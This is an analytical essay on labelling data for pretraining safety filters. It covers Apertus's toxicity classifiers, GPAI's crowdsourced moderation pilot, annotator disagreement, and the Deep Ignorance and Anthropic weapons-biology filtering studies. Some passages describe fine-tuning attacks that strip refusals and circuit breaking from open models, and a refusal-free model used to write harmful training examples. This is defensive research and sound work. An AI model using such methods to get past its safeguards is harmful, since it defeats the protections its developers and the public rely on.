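| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.4% | 60.6% |

The instructions mattered much more than the choice of model. With the best instructions for each, the four models were within two percentage points of one another.

The model's 73% is above the rate at which any two volunteers agreed with each other (66%) but below the rate at which a volunteer agreed with the majority (83%). The volunteers were unanimous on 52% of prompts.

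The 83% is not a fair comparison, because each volunteer's own vote helps determine the majority, while the model had no vote. Three people answering by coin flip would each agree with their majority 75% of the time.

If the team scored the model against individual labels, the fair comparison is 66%, the rate at which one volunteer's label matched another's. The highest possible score is then 83%, because a classifier that gives one answer per prompt can't match more labels than the majority answer does.

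If the team scored the model against majority verdicts, the fair comparison is how often one more volunteer would have agreed with the majority of the others. The published figures don't include this, but the rate of unanimity gives a rough range. Assume three volunteers per prompt, and consider two extremes:

- **Every prompt is equally hard.** Each volunteer gives the more common answer 80% of the time. Three volunteers are then unanimous on 52% of prompts, and a fourth agrees with their majority 74% of the time.
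- **Prompts are either obvious or toss-ups.** Volunteers always agree on 36% of prompts and answer the rest at random. They are again unanimous on 52%, but a fourth agrees with their majority only 68% of the time.

On either reading, Qwen3-32B did about as well as one more volunteer would have, so it could replace a single volunteer. But the volunteers often disagreed about what counts as controversial.

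The team appears to have used one verdict per prompt. All 12 published accuracies for the models other than DeepSeek-R1 correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 214, and 800 labels would give each of 214 prompts three or four labels. If it did use one verdict per prompt, Qwen3-32B got 157 prompts right and the next two models got 155 and 154. Another sample of prompts could easily have produced a different winner. The 95% interval for Qwen3-32B's accuracy runs from about 67% to 79%, and its true accuracy is probably a little below 73%, because the best of 16 scores is usually partly due to luck.

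Using a small human-labelled set to choose a machine labeller is still sensible and takes little work. The set clearly separated the good combinations from those near 60%, and picking the wrong one of the top three would have reduced accuracy only slightly. But to measure the chosen labeller's accuracy, a project needs new labels that weren't used to choose it, just as it needs a fresh audit sample to test a filter.

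### Sorting prompts without deleting them

The team kept all the prompts in the data, but scored the answers differently depending on whether Qwen3-32B had classified the prompt as controversial. For 380,537 non-controversial prompts, the team used an existing reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. For 72,698 controversial prompts, some of them added from other datasets, Qwen3-32B scored each answer from 1 to 9 by how well it followed the Swiss AI Charter, 11 principles that the project had written. The team then trained Apertus on the scored answers from both groups.

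The categories overlap with safety. The prompts that Hernández-Cano and colleagues list as ideologically sensitive include a request for help flooding online forums with misleading health information about vaccines, which most people would call harmful rather than controversial. At worst, though, a mistake meant that answers to a prompt were scored by the wrong standard. An accuracy of 73% may be good enough for that, but it would be far too low for a filter that deletes documents, because harmful documents are rare and most of the flags would be wrong.

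### Where the toxicity labels came from

Apertus also had a filter that did delete pretraining text, and its labels came from elsewhere. The team trained a separate classifier for each of nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. Most of the labels came from ToxicCommons, a dataset by the French company PleIAs. For Chinese, the team added an existing set of comments labelled for sexism.

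A language model, Llama 3.1, labelled all 2 million passages in ToxicCommons. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) report in *Toxicity of the Commons* that people labelled only about 15 passages, which the team used to write the instructions and choose among three models. Claude 3 Haiku often refused to answer or gave scores that were too high, GPT-3.5 gave scores that were too low, and Llama 3.1 came closest to the human labels. But 15 passages allow only a very rough comparison, because even a model that agreed with people on all 15 could disagree with them on 18% of passages overall.

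Arnett and colleagues say they could not afford to pay people to check the machine labels, and add that using a model spared people from reading the material. Their work is an early example of a classifier trained on machine labels, an approach later projects have used on a much larger scale.

Llama scored each passage from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of bias: race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. Arnett and colleagues used the scores to train a small classifier, Celadon, which labels 100,000 passages in 5 minutes, compared with almost three and a half hours for Llama. On passages not used in training, Celadon gave the same score as Llama 80% of the time for violence and 98.5% of the time for disability. Arnett and colleagues caution that these high figures are misleading. Nearly 98% of the training passages scored zero for disability, so a program that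 always answered zero would do almost as well. The test also measures only how closely Celadon matches Llama, so when both make the same mistake, it is counted as correct.

The Apertus team trained its own classifiers on the ToxicCommons labels instead of using Celadon, and it set a much stricter standard. Because toxic examples were scarce, it counted a passage as toxic if its scores added up to more than zero. Arnett and colleagues had worried about oversensitive labels, so they left most passages with a total of 3 or less unchanged. They added a content warning to moderately toxic passages and had Llama rewrite the worst ones.

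The stricter standard matters most for violence. In Celadon's training set, about 70% of the passages with any toxicity scored above zero for violence. Arnett and colleagues found that Llama was highly sensitive to any description of a violent event. A classifier trained on such labels may learn to flag war reporting and history as well as threats.

The training text was also very different from the text that Apertus had to filter. ToxicCommons consists of public-domain books and newspapers, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries, with scanning errors. Arnett and colleagues created it because a classifier trained on modern web text did badly on old documents. For example, it gave higher scores to text with many capital letters and reacted to words such as "army". The Apertus team had the opposite problem. Its classifiers were trained on texts such as newspapers from 1850, which contain plenty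 of racism but no modern slang, and then used to filter the modern web.

### Why a fixed 5% cut ignores the base rate

The team scored every document in the text it was filtering and removed the top-scoring 5% in each language. With a fixed percentage, nobody has to decide what a score of 0.8 means in Polish compared with Portuguese, and a badly calibrated classifier can't remove half of a language's documents. But the cut is 5% however much of the text is harmful. The table shows the best possible results of a 5% cut, which assume a classifier that ranks every harmful document above every harmless one.

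| Harmful share of the documents | Highest possible precision | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 100% |
| 3.9% | 78% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 50% |

The middle row uses the rate that Mendu and colleagues found in FineWeb, the source of Apertus's English web text. The multilingual collection, FineWeb-2, has about 428 million German documents, so a 5% cut would remove about 21 million. If 0.5% of the German documents were harmful, at least 19 million of the removed documents would be harmless. If 10% were harmful, at least 21 million harmful documents would remain. A real classifier would do worse in both cases because it makes ranking mistakes.

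A program that scored documents at random would remove the same number of them, so the amount of text removed is no evidence that the filter works.

### Why balanced validation hides precision

The team trained each classifier on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic passages and set aside 10% of this balanced set for validation. It kept the version of each classifier that was most accurate on the validation passages.

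Balanced training is a reasonable way to learn from rare examples, but balanced validation inflates precision, even more than the first section's test of the Danish and Swedish classifier. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic passages and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Because half of the validation passages are toxic, 90% of its flags there would be correct. With the same error rates, precision would be 27% in a corpus where 3.9% of documents are toxic, and 4% in one where 0.5% are.

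Accuracy also measures how well a classifier splits the passages into two halves, but the filter uses only the top of the ranking, so the most accurate version might not be the best at putting the most toxic pages in the top 5%. The validation passages came from the same labelled data as the training passages, so a good result could not show that the classifier worked on modern web pages or matched human judgments. To test this, the team would have needed human labels on a random sample of web documents.

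### What the filter did not cover

The team exempted code, mathematics and two English collections, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, from the toxicity filter on the grounds that a filter for topic or educational value had already screened them. FineWeb-Edu was the only general English web collection in the first stage of training, so most of the English text used in that stage had not gone through the toxicity filter.

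The filter handled eight of FineWeb-2's 1,811 languages, plus English, which came from FineWeb. Those eight account for just over half of FineWeb-2's documents. There was no classifier for Japanese or for Russian, the largest language in FineWeb-2. ToxicCommons has no text in either language, so the available labels, rather than the risk, probably determined which languages were filtered.

### What Apertus 1.5 rechecked

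Apertus 1.5, the next version, added image and audio understanding and used the same toxicity filters on its text. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* that each new text source had to be public, pass a review of its license and origin, and improve a small test model's results. When describing how they prepared the data, they mention no new human labels for toxicity and no audit of what the old filters removed and missed.

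A recheck would have been worthwhile because the new sources include PDF documents, legal texts and synthetic data, which are quite different from 19th-century newspapers. The team did retrain the classifier that selects high-quality text in languages other than English, and extended it from 20 languages to 100. For images and audio, it mostly relied on the filtering that the datasets' publishers had done. It also used network blocklists when downloading images, but Xu and colleagues note that these were not a comprehensive scan for sexual or violent content.

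Safety tests on the finished model can't replace an audit of the filter. A model may refuse a harmful request because of its later training, even if the filter let through a lot of harmful text, and the tests can't show whether the filter deleted harmless pages.

Fixing the filter now would only partly help, because Apertus 1.5 continued training from the Apertus 1.0 models and may retain what they learned from text the filter missed. Starting again from scratch would take a lot of time and computing power. The main training run for the largest Apertus 1.0 model took about three months and more than 6 million GPU hours, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026).

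In each of the nine languages, volunteers could measure the filter's precision to within about 7 percentage points by reading 200 documents chosen at random from the 5% it removed. With three labels per document, that would take 5,400 labels, or about 1% of the number of ratings that OpenAssistant's volunteers gave. Measuring what the filter missed would take far more labels, because people would have to read thousands of the documents it kept in each language.

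## GPAI's proposal for public labelling, and what to do when annotators disagree

The Apertus volunteers were unanimous on only about half the prompts they rated, even though they all came from two Swiss universities. The general public would probably disagree more. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative, has nevertheless proposed that the public label training data and that classifiers learn from the labellers' disagreements.

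### Taking the labels away from companies

The proposal concerns the classifiers that social media companies use to find harmful posts, which each company trains on labels it collects privately. In *Crowdsourcing annotations for harmful content classifiers*, Chakraborti, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) object that companies therefore apply different definitions of harm, and that outsiders can't inspect the examples that determine what gets removed. Publishing a policy doesn't solve this, because in practice the training labels determine what a classifier treats as hate speech. Chakraborti et al. add that building separate training sets wastes effort, especially in regions with few resources.

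A company can also change its definition at any time. In January 2025, Meta relaxed its rules on hateful conduct and limited its automated scanning to fewer categories, according to Tech Policy Press' *India's Hate Speech Crisis and the Myth of Neutral Platforms* (2026).

Under GPAI's alternative, every platform in a region would train its classifiers on the same set of posts, labelled by a representative sample of the region's public, in effect an opinion poll on each post. Companies would test their classifiers on a shared part of the set kept out of training, so outsiders could compare them directly. Legal requirements to remove content would override the poll. Chakraborti and colleagues recommend the method mainly for political content and accept that it would not suit every kind of harm.

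Annotators would choose what the platform should do with a post, rather than say whether it is hateful. They could choose to remove it, downrank it (show it to fewer people), leave it alone or uprank it, and would have to weigh free speech against harm each time. The classifier would then predict what share of the public would choose each action, and a platform could be more lenient where opinion was divided.

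### The pilot in India

GPAI tested the idea on political posts in India. Ten people labelled tweets in 2023. In 2024, 17 people labelled another 333 tweets from the 2019 national election, and 20 people labelled 355 memes from around the 2024 election. The team grouped items by how much the labellers disagreed, apparently measured as the number of steps between the most lenient and the most severe label.

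| Degree of disagreement | Tweets | Memes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 (12%) | 27 (8%) |
| One step | 36 (11%) | 19 (5%) |
| Two steps | 134 (42%) | 93 (27%) |
| Three steps ("remove" and "uprank") | 109 (34%) | 207 (60%) |

The table leaves out 15 tweets and nine memes that most annotators reported as unclassifiable.

These figures exaggerate the disagreement because one person can move an item to the bottom row. If each of 17 annotators had a 2% chance of choosing "remove" by mistake, 29% of tweets would have at least one mistaken "remove". A larger panel will nearly always look more divided by this measure. But Chakraborti and colleagues also calculated entropy, which accounts for how many people chose each label, and found that moderate to high disagreement was common.

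The annotators were not a representative sample. Of the 17 who labelled tweets, 12 were men, 14 were Hindu, two were Muslim and ten lived in West Bengal. All had a degree or were studying for one. The team had looked for people from a range of backgrounds and describes the work as a small pilot. Research teams often lack the money to recruit more widely. In *Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study of moderation in low-resource languages, researchers say they often had to rely on undergraduates to label hate speech and could not offer them mental health support.

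To see whether a classifier could learn from the labels, the team trained three language models on 7,553 tweets from HASOC, an existing hate-speech dataset, then on 80% of its own tweets, and tested them on the remaining 20%. The best model, RoBERTa, had an F1 score of 0.77 on the four actions and 0.85 when the team merged them into two. Chakraborti and colleagues find these scores promising. The 0.85 is doubtful because F1 can't be higher than the average of precision and recall if all three are calculated in the same way, and the published precision and recall average only 0.83. The team also reports no comparison with a program that always picks the most common label. All these scores assume one correct answer per tweet, so they don't show whether a model predicted how annotators' opinions divided, which was the new part of the proposal.

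A platform that downranks a post also has to decide by how much. To help with this decision, the team had 25 people choose the more hateful tweet in each of 290 pairs. The team turned these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which every tweet has a strength θ and annotators choose tweet i over tweet j with probability θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ). For example, annotators would choose a tweet with strength 3 over one with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. The scores are the strengths that best fit the annotators' choices.

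For ten tweets that annotators compared in all 45 possible pairs, the rank correlation between these scores and the earlier labels was 0.64. With so few tweets, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about one time in 20. Among the other tweets, most of which appeared in only one or a few pairs, the correlation was 0.02. A version of the model that started from the earlier labels reached 0.92, mainly because most tweets had too few comparisons to move their scores away from those labels. Comparing 1,000 tweets in every possible pair would take 499,500 comparisons per annotator, so a larger project would need to compare each tweet more than a few times, but not with every other tweet.

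### What would carry over to a training corpus

The shared test set would be the most useful part for developers of language models. Developers now test their filters on different data, and some may not test them at all. But GPAI found its tweets through hashtags and account names, so they are a targeted sample. A corpus project would need a random sample of pages as well as a representative sample of people.

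The four actions also have equivalents for training data. A developer can delete a page, use it less often in training, leave it alone or repeat it. But the question for annotators would have to change, because dropping a page from a corpus doesn't silence anyone the way removing a post does. The page stays online, and the model loses some knowledge. People can also picture what a post does to its readers more easily than what a model might learn from a page.

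Choosing the region is a harder problem. GPAI would ask the public in the region where a platform operates to label data, but developers train one model on pages from around the world and release it worldwide. It's unclear which region's public should label a page in English.

Publishing the labels would go further than current transparency rules. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form for the summaries that developers of general-purpose models must publish under the EU's AI Act. Published labels would let outsiders check individual decisions, which a summary doesn't allow.

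### Training on a split vote

Suppose ten people read a page and six call it harmful. A majority vote labels the page harmful, just as it would if all ten had agreed. A soft label instead records the fraction who called it harmful, which is 0.6.

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce the sum of its penalties on each page. If the classifier gives this page a score of p, a standard penalty is −ln p with the majority label and −[0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p)] with the soft label.

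| Classifier's score | Penalty with majority label | Penalty with soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

The penalty keeps falling as the score approaches 1 with the majority label, but is lowest at 0.6 with the soft label. The soft label therefore teaches the classifier to give disputed pages middling scores, and the developer can then decide what to do with them. For example, a threshold of 0.5 would remove this page and one of 0.7 would keep it.

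Ten people give only a rough idea of wider opinion. If six of ten flag a page, the share of the population who would flag it could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. This uncertainty matters less for training a classifier, which learns from many similar pages, than for deciding about a single page.

A soft label also doesn't show whether a split vote reflects a difference of opinion or a mistake. In the first section's example, 1,350 documents received one vote out of three and would get a soft label of 0.33, although only three of them were harmful. The Dawid-Skene method has the opposite weakness, since it assumes that each document has one right answer and treats all disagreement as error.

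### How much depends on who labels

Some disagreement comes from annotators' beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts, of which five were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swear words. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, so the scale accounts for about a quarter of the variation between annotators. Those who considered hate speech harmful found the same posts more offensive (a correlation of 0.45).

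Race made less difference. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white annotators rated them 3.59. Recruiting a racially balanced panel would therefore not be enough to ensure a balance of attitudes.

More conservative annotators, and those with higher scores for racist beliefs, were also more likely to rate the posts in African American English as toxic. These posts were about things like shoes and home studios. Sap and colleagues note that earlier studies, some by Sap, found that classifiers wrongly flagged text in this dialect. If a pretraining filter did the same, it would remove some pages by people who write in the dialect, and the model would be trained on less of it.

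A second study used 571 posts and 173 annotators. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. The results for anti-Black posts were in the same direction but less clear, perhaps because the researchers replaced each attitude scale with a single question. They also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of annotators who scored high for racist beliefs. Perspective's scores can reproduce the beliefs of the people who labelled its examples.

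Most datasets have too few labels per item to study such differences. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected many more labels per conversation, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. One part has 990 conversations, each rated by 60 to 70 people from a pool of 173 in India and the United States. For the other part, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations against 16 safety criteria, so differences between groups can't be due to seeing different conversations. The team aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories.

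The team dropped 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104, in groups ranging from 13 multiracial raters to 25 white raters. Latine raters agreed most among themselves by a standard measure of reliability, but white raters agreed most by the share who chose the most popular answer. A claim that one group labels more consistently than another should therefore specify the measure.

This part of DICES took 36,400 sets of ratings, enough to have three people rate each of about 12,000 conversations. Even with 104 raters, the data can't reliably show what the smallest group, multiracial raters, thinks of a single conversation. If about half of the 13 raters in that group call a conversation unsafe, the 95% margin of error is about 27 percentage points.

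### Predicting each group's answer

A classifier can partly overcome this by learning each group's tendencies from many items. Aroyo and colleagues cite work by Davani and others, who trained one network with a separate output for each annotator and got better results on subjective tasks such as hate speech detection. A project could instead use one output per group.

Suppose the page that six of ten people flagged concerns an ethnic minority. Five of the ten annotators belong to that minority and all five flagged the page, but only one of the other five did. If the minority makes up 10% of the population, a representative panel would judge the page differently.

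| Method | Half the panel from the minority | Representative panel |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harmful | Safe |
| Soft label | 0.6 | 0.28 on average |
| Separate groups | 1.0 and 0.2 | 1.0 and 0.2 |

The 0.28 is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.2. In GPAI's representative sample, the rest of the public would outvote the people the page attacks. Soft labels wouldn't prevent this unless the threshold was very low.

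Separate predictions at least show that the groups disagree. Somebody still has to choose the groups and decide what to do about the disagreement. Removing every page that any group wants removed would protect minorities, but it would also let supporters of a political party remove criticism of it.

### One written policy or many opinions

The alternative is to write one policy and train annotators to apply it. A policy can protect a small group whatever the majority thinks, and people can criticize and amend it. A single policy also gives precision and recall a clear meaning, since both assume a correct answer. Much disagreement has causes other than differing opinions. The two Czech annotators in the first section, for example, had understood the question differently.

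*Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (2021), a study of posts in Indian WhatsApp groups that stir up fear of Muslims, shows what the training can involve. Two PhD students labelled 500 posts and settled their differences to create a reference set. Seven undergraduates then labelled 80 of these posts, discussed their mistakes and labelled 80 more. In the second round, most of them correctly labelled at least 70% of the posts containing fear speech. Some may have done much better, but 70% is well below the 85% that the first section assumes for annotators. The undergraduates were also learning to match the judgement of only two people.

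Insisting on one answer can remove difficult items from the data. *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021) describes part of the dataset GPAI used for its first round of training. Annotators were told to leave out cases that even people find hard to decide, but a filter will constantly encounter such cases. Their absence may help explain why RoBERTa had an F1 score of 0.88 on HASOC and only 0.77 on GPAI's four actions, though GPAI's dataset was also much smaller and used different labels.

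Some projects add a middle category instead. *IndicGuard* (2026), a safety dataset for Indian languages, includes the label "Needs Caution" to reduce the risk of suppressing satire, scholarship and political debate. This is useful, but it records that annotators find a post borderline, not that they disagree about it. Ten people who all choose "downrank" agree that a post is borderline. A post that five people label "remove" and five label "leave" gets the same average, −1, on the numerical scale GPAI used for its comparisons (from −2 for "remove" to 1 for "uprank"), even though none of them considers it borderline.

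A project should therefore write one policy that makes the question clear, and store each annotator's answer separately. Storing only the majority answer would lose the individual answers, which are enough to work out the majority later. The policy should also state what share of flags justifies removal and whether some groups' answers count for more on certain subjects.

### Open participation and bad faith

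GPAI recruited its annotators, but if a project lets anyone join, some people will label in bad faith, and groups may organize to get certain pages flagged or passed (brigading). A classifier trained on their labels could spread the effect to millions of unlabelled pages. OpenAI's classifier learned to associate the phrase "all immigrants." with hate from only 21 examples, so a few dozen false labels on pages about a religion or a party might be enough to skew a classifier.

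Assigning pages at random is an easy defence against annotators who work together. If 5% of annotators are colluding and three people label each page, the colluders will hold a majority on only 0.7% of pages, but if they can choose their pages, they can hold a majority on any page they like. GPAI's 2024 interface let annotators skip tweets, which was harmless with 17 recruits but would let a hostile group skip until it reached its targets. An open project could instead let volunteers opt out of whole categories in advance. Random assignment also fails if the group can register enough fake accounts.

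Test items with known answers catch careless annotators. A person who guesses has a 17% chance of getting at least seven out of ten yes-or-no questions right, but less than a 1% chance of getting at least 28 out of 40. This is a reason to keep adding test items throughout the work, as the Wikipedia study of personal attacks did. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), three native speakers labelled each tweet, and every batch included four known positives, two of them from categories for which GPT-5.1 had generated examples. Known positives are particularly useful when harm is rare, because an annotator who marks everything safe would otherwise be right nearly every time.

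But a person who labels honestly except on one subject will pass every test that doesn't cover that subject. Tests can also exclude sincere people. The DICES team dropped 15% of its American raters, compared with about 2% in the Wikipedia study. One of its criteria for dropping a rater was giving every conversation the same label. Most raters who did this were probably not trying, but somebody who believed that a chatbot's words can't be unsafe would have done the same.

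Reputation weighting counts some annotators' labels more than others', usually according to how often each has agreed with the rest, so it shares the weakness of majority vote. In the example above, minority annotators flag pages that most people approve, so their labels would count for less. Calculating reputation separately for each kind of harm otherwise makes sense, but here it would reduce these annotators' influence most on hatred directed at them.

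Community Notes, the system that X uses to add context to posts and that Meta adopted in the United States in 2025, publishes a note only if people who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. A like-minded group, however large, therefore can't publish a note by itself. For safety labels, though, such a rule would make it hard to flag a page that only its targets recognize as hateful.

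There is little evidence on how well any of these defences would hold up against an organized attack on safety labels. OpenAssistant had points, reports and volunteer moderators, but some volunteers still submitted text from ChatGPT.

### A publicly labelled web crawl

If Common Crawl's pages came with public safety labels, every developer could use the same ones. Common Crawl already distributes other labels this way. Its *Announcing GneissWeb Annotations* (October 2025) introduced labels that show whether each document meets the quality standard of GneissWeb, an IBM dataset, and whether it belongs to a category such as medicine, education, technology or science. Users can combine these labels with existing information such as a page's language. Common Crawl also labels whole hosts, so users can find websites where more than half of the high-quality pages are medical.

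Programs made all of these labels, and none of the labels in the announcement are about safety. They could still help people check a safety filter. For example, if the filter removed an unusually large share of the pages labelled medical, people could read some of the removed pages to see whether it was mistaking health advice for harmful content.

Safety labels exist for samples of the crawl. Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o label a million pages, but people labelled only 491. There still appears to be no large random sample with public human labels. If ten people labelled each of 10,000 random pages, that would take 100,000 labels, less than twice as many as the FineWeb-C volunteers gave. At a base rate of 0.5%, about 50 of the pages would be harmful, which is enough for a rough estimate of a filter's recall. The project would have to keep part of the sample secret so that developers couldn't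 train on it.

Users would also want to know who the annotators were. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) includes a field for annotators' demographics and uses DICES as an example. But publishing details about each annotator can identify them. GPAI withheld its annotators' names but printed each one's age, sex, education, occupation, caste category, religion and state. Acquaintances could probably recognize some of them, which is a risk for people who have judged posts about political parties. Publishing broad age bands and regions instead would be safer.

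A public list of harmful pages would help people find them. For its quality labels, Common Crawl used a Bloom filter from IBM, a compact file that can be used to check whether a given page is in a set but doesn't contain a readable list. A Bloom filter of harmful pages would not keep their addresses secret, because Common Crawl publishes an index of its pages and anyone could check them one by one. Labels on a random sample of 10,000 pages would reveal about 50 harmful addresses, compared with about 5 million for a crawl of a billion pages.

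## Weapons biology and child abuse images, which the public cannot label

Most adults can recognize a threat or a slur, even if they disagree about where to draw the line, but few can tell whether a virology paper would help someone make a weapon. Publishing a list of the papers that would is itself risky. The law bars almost everyone from searching for or viewing sexual images of children, so a project can't ask volunteers to label them. Developers have found ways to filter both kinds of material, but with little involvement from people outside a small group of experts and authorized bodies.

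### A biology filter built from experts' papers

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering a language model's training data can prevent it from learning dangerous biology. It focused mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A developer can train such a model to refuse harmful requests, but users can undo this with a little further training, known as fine-tuning. The team hoped that a model which had never learned the information would be much harder to alter in this way.

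The labels came from WMDP, a benchmark written by subject experts. It covers "proxy" knowledge, specialist facts related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. WMDP provides 24,453 scientific papers containing such knowledge and 66,360 on general biology. It uses keywords to keep sensitive topics out of the general group, so expert judgement was probably used mostly for the first group. The WMDP datasets and tests, which also cover other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to make.

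The filter had two stages. For the first, a language model, Llama 3.3, extracted specialist terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers. The team dropped terms that were also common in general biology, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A program then searched about 410 million web documents for these terms. It flagged the roughly 34.5 million documents that contained at least two of them and passed the other 91.6%.

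In the second stage, a small classifier called ModernBERT judged the flagged documents. Its training examples had three sources:

| Source of the example | Proxy knowledge | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Documents labelled by WMDP's makers | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Machine-written versions of labelled documents | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web documents labelled by Llama 3.3 | 6,485 | 53,051 |

Nearly all the expert-labelled documents were scientific papers, and a classifier trained only on them might have missed the same facts in a lecture or a news article. The team therefore had a model rewrite papers as articles, lectures and exams, and also added real web pages labelled by machine. Only 37% of the final examples were documents that WMDP's makers had labelled.

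Building and running both stages took 0.83% as many calculations as training the language model, but a larger share of machine time. The filtering run occupied 80 graphics processors for a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training. That is still practical, and the share would fall for a larger model trained on the same text.

### What the blocklist caught and missed

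The blocklist flagged 98% of the proxy documents in the team's tests. The tests were too easy to show that it caught the vast majority of such documents in the corpus, though O'Brien and colleagues take the result as a sign that it did. One test used papers from the collection that had supplied the blocklist's terms. The other added web documents that Llama had labelled, all of which the blocklist had already flagged. Neither test could show whether the blocklist misses web pages that explain the same facts in plainer words.

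Precision was much lower. Llama assigned about 11% of a sample of 75,000 flagged web documents to the proxy category. If those labels were correct and the sample was typical, about 3.9 million of the 34.5 million flagged documents contained proxy knowledge and some 30 million did not.

The team nevertheless used the blocklist alone to filter the pretraining data for its two main models, deleting all 34.5 million flagged documents, because it preferred to remove too much rather than too little. The last stage of training used a smaller collection with more science and more questions and answers. The team again filtered this data with only the blocklist for one model, but for the other it also ran the classifier on the flagged documents and restored those that scored below about 1%, a threshold almost as cautious as the one Redwood Research used for injuries.

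### Effects on knowledge and general ability

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and trained on 550 billion tokens. The biology tests came from WMDP, but a model could answer many of the original questions without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46%, and three other models could answer 405 of the questions from the options alone. The team removed those 405 from its multiple-choice test. In a second test, the model never saw the options together, and the team checked which answer it gave the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

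| Filter on pretraining data | Filter on last stage | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering removed almost all measurable knowledge on the test that hid the answer options. On the multiple-choice test, it removed only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, though the filtered models may still have picked up cues from the way the options were written. The differences between the three filtered models are small enough to be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that the classifier let through more dangerous knowledge than the blocklist alone.

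General ability, the average of four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading, hardly changed even though the filter had deleted one document in 12. The apparent gain in the third row comes mostly from one reading test, on which the unfiltered model scored 47% in one comparison and 52% in another. EleutherAI led the work, and its shorter account, *Deep Ignorance*, concludes that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. That is reasonable for these tests, but broad averages could miss a loss of knowledge about, say, vaccines or livestock disease.

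### Resistance to fine-tuning

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on the WMDP proxy papers for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two processors. The models relearned some of the material but still scored below the unfiltered model. For comparison, the team used circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful topics. A small amount of fine-tuning undid it. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid it, but that text taught the filtered models no dangerous biology.

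O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that an attacker who can run 100 could easily run thousands more, but they expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. If so, the labels are dangerous, because the attack used the same expert-selected papers as the filter. Anyone who published such a set to help developers build filters would also give attackers the text they need. WMDP's makers share the papers only with people who register, and O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents their filter had removed. The publicly labelled test set that GPAI proposed for political posts would be a mistake for weapons biology.

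Filtering also can't stop a model from using information it is given. In a test with 1,000 new questions, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. Combining filtering with circuit breaking helped, but no model withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

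The tests measured recall of facts rather than the ability to do laboratory work. The models were also small and not trained as assistants. The result may not hold for a much more capable model, which could work out some missing facts from general biology.

Filtering doesn't seem to make models resist fine-tuning for every kind of harm. When O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, the filtering hadn't consistently made them harder to fine-tune for harmful use. They suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, so a filter can remove them, whereas a tendency to insult people or comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If this hypothesis, which is based on a few experiments, is right, filtering is hardest to undo for material that volunteers can't judge, and easier to undo for the hate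 speech and abuse that they can.

### Anthropic's filter and its synthetic labels

Anthropic ran a similar experiment covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had no labelled documents with which to compare classifiers, so they had a language model write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and a version without the usual refusals wrote harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. Each document's label depended on the question it answered, so no expert had to read thousands of pages.

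The team compared five types of classifier, some in more than one version:

| Type | How it judges a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name matching | Measures how densely names from a list of harmful items occur | Lowest |
| FastText | Learns from labelled examples which words and word pairs suggest harm | Very low |
| Fine-tuned model | A small language model learns from labelled examples | Moderate |
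| Prompted model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet applies a written definition of harm | High |
| Holdout loss | Checks whether a model specialised in harmful text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does | High |

The prompted model did best on the synthetic documents, with an F1 score of 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned model with 0.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used the fine-tuned model instead. They also tried combining the fine-tuned model with either name matching or the prompted model.

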